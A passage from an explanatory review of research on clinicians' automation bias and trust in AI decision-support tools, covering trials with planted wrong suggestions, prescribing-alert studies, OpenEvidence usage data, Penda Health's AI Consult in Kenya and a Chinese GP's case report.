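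The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 17 to 53 percent with perceived support and from 79 to 100 percent without it. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the gap the citations caused, because the researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her first choice may have read a passage generously and then switched. Her doubt would then explain both the rating and the switch. To separate these effects, researchers would have to attach supporting, merely relevant and contradictory passages at random to right and wrong answers.

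The results may not apply to prescribing. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer among the options, whereas a prescriber has to come up with the drug, dose and schedule. CORA also ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model well behind the best current models. A better model would be wrong less often, but that alone would not make it easier for physicians to reject its remaining errors.

### Wrong suggestions to physicians with AI training

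*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which the researchers controlled whether the advice was wrong. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o.

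Half of the physicians got ChatGPT's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the suggestions for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Three reviewers graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each physician was in.

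Physicians with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed suggestions scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered suggestions and 76.1 percent with flawed ones. Only half the cases contained errors, so the average drop in score on those cases may have been about twice the overall difference.

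These numbers don't show how often physicians gave up a right answer, because both groups had AI advice and no group worked without it. If the physicians would have scored 73 percent without AI, the flawed suggestions did no net harm, and the good ones helped the other group. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports such a loss of benefit. A model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but the improvement was much smaller when the model's output was biased.

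The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Physicians were still vulnerable to the tool's errors after 20 hours of training, even though using it was optional.

### Automation bias in drug decisions

The best experimental evidence on drug decisions comes from research on software older than today's language models. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, asked 26 British general practitioners (GPs) to prescribe for 20 fictional patients. After each prescription, a simulated program offered advice, and the GP could change the prescription. The advice was wrong for six patients.

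The GPs' accuracy rose from 50.4 to 58.3 percent. They corrected 68 prescriptions and changed 27 from right to wrong. Goddard calculates that they followed 27 of the 156 pieces of wrong advice, or 17.3 percent, but the 156 include cases where the GP was already wrong and had no right answer to give up.

This result can be roughly compared with the dermatology study's. If the GPs were right at first in about half of those 156 cases, as they were overall, they started with about 79 right prescriptions. They changed 27 of these, or 34 percent, to wrong ones, so they resisted wrong advice about 66 percent of the time. The rate for physicians in the dermatology study was 64.6 percent. The two rates may be close partly by chance, since the studies used different tasks and error rates.

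Goddard also found that GPs who said afterwards that they trusted the simulated program changed their prescriptions more often than those who distrusted it. They also switched from a right prescription to a wrong one more often, though that difference was not statistically significant. The GPs' general trust in decision support, which they had rated beforehand, made no clear difference.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 Australian medical students fictional patients and lists of drugs to order. One drug on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out. For some patients the prescribing software gave no alerts, for some it gave correct ones, and for others it missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one.

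| Alerts | Students ordered the dangerous drug | Students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 percent | 7.4 percent |
| Correct | 8.3 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Wrong | 77.8 percent | 64.3 percent |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors, but students made many more errors with wrong alerts than with no alerts. They had been told in the instructions that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check in the drug reference.

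The high override rates for alerts in hospitals may differ from this result because a poor reputation can lead to alert fatigue and a good one to automation bias. Hospital doctors have learned from experience that most alerts are irrelevant, whereas the students had just heard that these were highly accurate.

More experienced clinicians may be better at resisting wrong suggestions from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. Jones and colleagues saw their students follow a wrong answer more often after a run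 of right ones.

Physicians may give up a right answer partly out of ordinary deference to a second opinion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment that gave clinicians wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy under both labels.

A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a medication error. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these misreadings, and in 10 percent of cases the patient received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

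### Physicians' trust in an AI that shows its searches

If a citation can persuade physicians, a visible record of the whole search might persuade them more. Yan, Fang and colleagues tested this in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (June 2026). Agentic AI chooses and runs its own tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, while it works on an answer.

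Three US physicians reviewed answers to 315 cases, each with a medical image. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. For each case, a physician ranked the three answers by willingness to adopt them.

In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a pulse of 194. The version without tools recommended adenosine, the standard drug for her heart rhythm. The version with tools also began with adenosine, but then searched for whether it was safe in asthma, found a guideline that advised against it, and switched to verapamil, the reference answer. A physician could read the search and the guideline on the screen.

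The physicians judged the reasoning with tools more trustworthy in 84 percent of all cases and 90 percent of treatment cases. The most common reason was that the model had cited literature or a guideline. But more trust did not mean much better judgment about wrong answers:

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians ranked first (over-reliance) | 49 (23.9 percent) | 67 (27.4 percent) |
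| Right answers that physicians did not rank first (distrust) | 5 (4.6 percent) | 37 (52.9 percent) |

With visible tool use, distrust of right answers almost disappeared, but over-reliance on wrong ones barely changed. The 3.5-point difference in over-reliance could easily be due to chance.

The ranking method exaggerates both problems, however, because physicians had to rank one answer first in every case. If all three were wrong, choosing the least bad one counted as over-reliance, even if the physician would have used none of them. If two were right, one of them had to count as distrusted. The 52.9 percent may therefore largely reflect cases in which the versions with and without tools were both right.

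The tools also changed the answers. The version with tools was right in 34.9 percent of cases, and the counts imply about 22 percent for the version without them. To measure the effect of seeing the steps, researchers would have to show physicians the same answer with and without its search record. The rankings also measure something closer to trust than to reliance, since the physicians never made a decision of their own that the AI could change.

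### Answering first, opening the source and training

The dermatology physicians and Goddard's GPs all answered before seeing any advice, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Answering first gives a physician something to compare the AI's advice with, but neither study had a group that saw the advice from the start, so neither can show whether answering first led physicians to give up fewer right answers.

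Other experiments, including the test of advice timing with pharmacists checking pills, have compared AI giving the first opinion with AI giving the second. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses in both orders. That trial concerned diagnosis, and an average improvement doesn't show how often physicians resisted wrong advice.

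*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which physicians set doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. They changed their dose in 105 of 228 trials (46 percent). Their first doses for the same patient varied widely, so a change from right to wrong is harder to define here than in a multiple-choice test.

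A study of drug decisions gives more direct evidence on whether opening the source helps. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) went back to the 120 medical students and examined when they had opened the drug reference. After a false alarm, 82.8 percent of those who didn't open the safe drug's entry wrongly left the drug out, compared with 45.9 percent of those who did open it, even though the entry contradicted the alert.

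The software was especially harmful when it missed a danger. Students opened the entry for the dangerous drug 47 percent of the time without the alert system, but only 15 percent of the time when the system was on and failed to warn them. A pharmacist who reads only the prescriptions that a language model flags similarly risks missing the errors it doesn't flag.

The researchers didn't assign students to open the reference, so the careful students who did may have been better prescribers anyway. Those who read an entry and still erred may have skimmed it, since students who avoided errors spent more of their time on the references. Telling people to check is also unlikely to be enough. Lyell and colleagues note that automation bias has persisted in earlier studies that prompted users to verify.

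Software could make checking easier by showing, next to the recommendation, the source sentence that gives the dose and schedule. Chanda and colleagues suggest also showing whether the source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, but their study did not test this. A language model would presumably have to make this classification, and it could be wrong about the source as well as the dose.

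The evidence for training is weaker. The Pakistani trial tested it on diagnosis, not drugs, and had no untrained group for comparison. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial that tested warnings instead. In it, 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. As a warning, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

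The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most promising of the remedies because it marked which answers to doubt, so physicians didn't have to doubt them all. But the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

The traffic light may also work less well for real errors than for planted ones, because several models can make the same mistake. In the test of banned drugs, all five models usually chose the outdated drug, so a rating averaged across similar models could have shown a green light beside it. The trial involved only diagnosis, so nobody knows how well such a signal would work for prescriptions.

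## What clinicians report and what they keep using

An experiment can record a clinician's reaction in the minutes after a wrong answer. Researchers need surveys and usage records to learn whether that reaction lasts. These cover months or years but seldom identify which answers were wrong.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues, who tested 11 models for medical hallucinations, also ran an online survey in late 2024. They report that among 70 clinicians, 91.8 percent had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7 percent thought they could harm patients.

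### Who answered the survey

Neither 91.8 percent nor 84.7 percent can be a share of all 70 people. For the first figure, 64 of 70 is 91.4 percent and 65 of 70 is 92.9 percent. Some people evidently skipped questions, and the survey's other counts suggest the true denominators. Sixty-one people answered a question about how often the models are correct, and 56 of 61 is 91.8 percent. Fifty-nine rated the impact of hallucinations, and 50 of 59 is 84.7 percent.

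Fifty-nine people rated how much hallucinations affected their own work, from 1 (no impact) to 5 (severe problem). Fifty of them, or 84.7 percent, chose 2 or more, and 22 of those 50 chose 2, a low impact. If the 84.7 percent figure comes from this question, it doesn't measure danger to patients. When asked about patients' health, 21 respondents saw an effect, 15 saw none and 22 were unsure.

The word "clinicians" is also too broad for this group. Of the 75 people who took part, 23 were physicians, 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts. They reported hallucinations most often in literature reviews (38 mentions) and much less often in treatment recommendations (13). The 91.8 percent could therefore include someone who had caught a false citation but never asked about a drug.

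People also chose whether to answer, and those who have encountered a hallucination have more to say about it. Suppose 1,000 people see an invitation and half of them have encountered a hallucination. If 55 of that half respond but only 5 of the others do, the survey will put the share who have encountered one at 92 percent instead of 50. Self-selection could also inflate trust, because people who had given up on AI had little reason to take part. Forty of the 75 respondents used AI every day.

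Thirty respondents reported high trust in the models' answers, 25 moderate trust and 12 low trust. Most had apparently encountered hallucinations and still trusted the models at least moderately, perhaps because they checked the answers. Fifty-one, or 85 percent of those who answered, said they had compared a hallucination with other sources, and 12 had asked a colleague. But respondents were asked what they did "to verify the information," wording that encourages people to report checking. The survey also measured trust only once, so it can't show whether anyone's trust fell after an error.

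Newer figures cover more people but mostly measure AI use. More than 80 percent of physicians use AI for work, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*. The article's examples are largely administrative, such as insurance authorizations and summaries of notes, so the figure is little evidence of whether physicians use AI for drug questions or still trust it after a mistake.

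### 271 million questions to OpenEvidence

The largest record of clinical use comes from OpenEvidence, the search tool that gave pharmacists in Wisconsin an answer with a dangerously high dose of a heart drug. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of about 271 million questions that US clinicians had sent to the tool since January 2024. The 952,008 clinicians included 556,200 physicians, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The number of monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Jeannot (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence*, a French-language summary, that 90 percent of users return from one month to the next.

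Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the study, and the JAMA Network licenses its content to the company. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work with federal funding, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The company benefits from evidence of heavy use, but counting questions leaves less room for bias in its favor than scoring accuracy would.

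Use could hardly have grown this fast if errors were driving clinicians away in large numbers, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that hallucinations destroy trust. But rapid growth can hide many departures. The counts imply that about 249,000 clinicians, or 26 percent of those who had ever used the tool, did not use it in June 2026. Even with a 90 percent return rate, about 70,000 of 700,000 users would be absent the following month. Absent clinicians may have seen a wrong dose, been on vacation, or switched to a rival tool.

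Of the physicians' questions, 33.1 percent were about treatment and management and 13.9 percent were about diagnosis. Jeannot notes that most published evaluations of such tools concern diagnosis or exam questions, so little is known about how accurately they answer the questions doctors ask most. The recent trials of automation bias also tested diagnosis, so they don't address treatment questions either.

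Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 percent of questions fell outside the physician's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, where doctors see every kind of illness, so these questions weren't necessarily about unfamiliar conditions. But a cardiologist is less likely to recognize a wrong dose of a seizure drug than of a heart drug.

### Why continued use does not prove trust

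Two doctors could each ask OpenEvidence ten questions a day even if only one of them trusts its answers. She copies the doses into her orders. The other doctor thinks the summaries are unreliable, but the tool finds relevant papers quickly, so he opens those instead. A record of their questions would not show this difference.

Clinicians may also return to the tool because it is free and fast, or because the alternative is searching for papers at midnight while a patient waits. The *JAMA* study did not measure the accuracy of the answers or patient outcomes, so nobody can use its data to compare a clinician's use of the tool before and after a mistake.

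Low use is equally hard to interpret, because clinicians can ignore a tool without distrusting it.

### Ignored alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Its software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit and return a color. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens an alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can leave the decision unchanged. In one case, a red alert helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

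An earlier version of Penda's software gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60 percent of visits and often disregarded correct advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a later version that gave advice automatically. Their study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the software recorded alerts but did not show them.

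At first, showing the alerts made almost no difference. In both groups, between 35 and 40 percent of visits ended with at least one red response unresolved. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally sound, and found practical reasons why clinicians hadn't acted on them. The system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so advice arrived late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, when changing a prescription was awkward.

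Penda then took several steps to raise uptake:

- Engineers rewrote the software so that it responded in under three seconds on average.
- Managers coached clinicians to write their notes before sending the patient on.
- A respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, and training sessions discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care.
- Each clinician with the tool received a personal rate of unresolved red alerts and a ranking against colleagues.

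The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40 percent among those who could not. Clinicians also began to avoid triggering the alerts, and the share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent.

Care also improved, according to physicians who reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3 percent less common with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the following seven weeks, they were 12.7 percent less common (confidence interval 6.8 to 18.3). The results imply treatment errors in about 49 percent of visits with the tool and 57 percent without it. Clinicians with the tool were also less likely to prescribe inappropriate drugs.

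These treatment errors include missing advice and follow-up as well as wrong drugs. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed on whether the treatment contained an error, with an agreement score of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the reviewers.

The ranking of clinicians may be unreliable, because clinicians rank higher for clearing a red alert whether or not the alert is right. The reviewers found a treatment error in 68 percent of visits in which the treatment alert stayed red, so in roughly a third of these visits the clinician may have been right to leave the plan alone. They also found treatment errors in 34 percent of visits that ended with a green response. A clinician who takes the green checkmark as approval would miss those errors.

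The drop in ignored alerts therefore shows that clinicians relied on the tool more, but not that they trusted it more. Penda had made the tool faster, changed how clinicians worked and told them how they ranked, and any of these could have increased reliance even if trust stayed the same. All 36 clinicians who answered an anonymous survey said the tool improved their care, and 75 percent called the effect substantial. The other 21 clinicians with access didn't answer and may have thought less of it.

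Penda's staff can file a safety report when a patient is harmed or nearly harmed. Korom and colleagues found no report in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. This is reassuring about obvious, serious harm, but staff can file a report only if someone notices the harm and suspects that the visit caused it.

### Better treatment plans, similar recoveries

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested whether AI Consult improves patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study.

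ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Antibiotic-related costs were lower in the AI group. According to epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which group each case came from found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group.

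The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe. The trial supports that claim for short-term failures, but only about 200 of the 9,691 patients had such a failure, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The low failure rate also helps explain how clinicians come to trust a tool. Reviewers in the earlier study found a treatment error in about half of the visits, while about 98 percent of patients in the trial avoided treatment failure. If both figures are roughly right, most patients with a flawed treatment plan don't get noticeably worse within two weeks. A clinician who follows bad advice will usually see the patient recover, and may well credit the advice.

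However, a clinician will remember a dramatic success. Njeri, who works with AI Consult, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child whose condition she would have missed "on any other day." She credits the tool with prompting her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. That experience could reasonably raise her trust a great deal, but it doesn't show how often the tool is wrong about other patients.

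### A true detail that looked invented

Clinicians can also lose trust over a correct answer. Sun and Sun (2026), in *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To*, describe how a senior general practitioner in Shenzhen, China, used an AI assistant in his hospital's office software for three months. He has more than thirty years of experience and is one of the paper's two authors. He believed the assistant ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

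One of his patients had a complicated illness, either spinal cord inflammation or a clotting disorder. The assistant first ranked the clotting disorder as more likely. Specialists favored inflammation, and the patient received steroids. After the doctor uploaded more records, the assistant gave a confident justification that cited "T2 hyperintensity at T12-L1," a bright area on a scan near the lower end of the spinal cord. He didn't remember this finding from any radiology report and took it for a hallucination.

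He searched the records and found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note. The assistant had apparently combined several documents without naming the note or giving its date. Sun and Sun call this a perceived hallucination, because a real detail looks invented when the reader can't see where it came from.

His suspicion was sensible even though the detail was in the records, because a radiologist's report is direct evidence about a scan, while another doctor's note may repeat or interpret the finding. Without sources, a doctor can also mistake the model's guess for something in the patient's chart. Sun and Sun recommend that each important claim link to its source and show the document's type, author and date. They also want software to separate facts in the record from the model's inferences.

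Another of their cases did involve bad drug advice. A teenager with a cold had G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which some drugs can destroy red blood cells. The assistant described one drug as both "not recommended" and "generally safe," and cited web pages of uneven quality. The doctor saw the contradiction on the screen, so he looked the drug up in a reference he trusted.

The false alarm about the scan probably took him more work than the real error about the drug, because he could settle the drug question in one reference book but had to search reports and notes to trace a single phrase. Sun and Sun did not measure his trust, and one experienced doctor can't represent the profession. Their account shows that visible sources could keep a tool from losing trust it deserves, although the dermatology experiment found that a citation can also persuade physicians to accept a wrong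 answer.

### Four responses to an error

A clinician who notices an error in a tool's answer can stop using the tool, check its answers more, use it only for safer questions, or carry on as before. A company that knew when a clinician had reported a wrong answer could look in its logs for each of these reactions.

| Response | What the logs would show afterwards |
|---|---|
| Stop using the tool | No more questions |
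| Check more | As many questions, but more opened sources |
| Limit use | Fewer questions on risky subjects such as children's doses, and as many on others |
| Carry on unchanged | The same questions and the same habits |

The logs would not show when a doctor checks a separate drug reference, so researchers would also have to interview some of the clinicians. The published evidence is much less direct.

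**Stopping use.** Laboratory experiments show that trust falls sharply after an error, but the pharmacists who checked pills had to finish all their bottles and couldn't stop using the AI. In the survey by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 11 respondents reported that they had refrained from using AI "for similar tasks," which the paper describes more broadly as "ceasing use." The absent OpenEvidence users may include people who left after an error, but nobody has published their reasons.

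**Checking more.** The most common response survey respondents reported was comparing the hallucination with other sources, which 51 of them did. The Shenzhen doctor did the same with both the drug and the scan, and pharmacists in the pill experiment looked longer at the pictures when the AI's advice was bad. These are all checks of a single suspicious answer, and they don't show that people went on to check later answers that looked fine, where extra checking would matter most. The medical students who skipped the drug reference despite instructions to use it are a reason to doubt that people do.

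Some clinicians keep using the tool but limit what they use it for. The 11 respondents who avoided similar tasks fit best here. The Shenzhen doctor similarly valued the assistant for quick questions, such as whether the antibiotic moxifloxacin can cause fatigue, but found it less reliable for patients with special risks because it couldn't consult authoritative drug databases. Limiting use seems the most sensible response if the clinician chooses the right questions. A common side effect is easy to confirm, and a mistake about it will often do little damage. A large share of the questions physicians ask OpenEvidence are outside their own fields, which suggests that many don't limit themselves to subjects they know well, though these physicians may never have noticed an error.

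Eleven survey respondents said they had ignored a hallucination and moved on. They may have rejected one bad answer and kept their habits, which could be reasonable if the tool is usually right and they already check its doses. The 90 percent of OpenEvidence users who return each month may include many such people, but may equally include people who now check everything. Clinicians who never notice a hallucination also carry on as before, but they can't report it in a survey.
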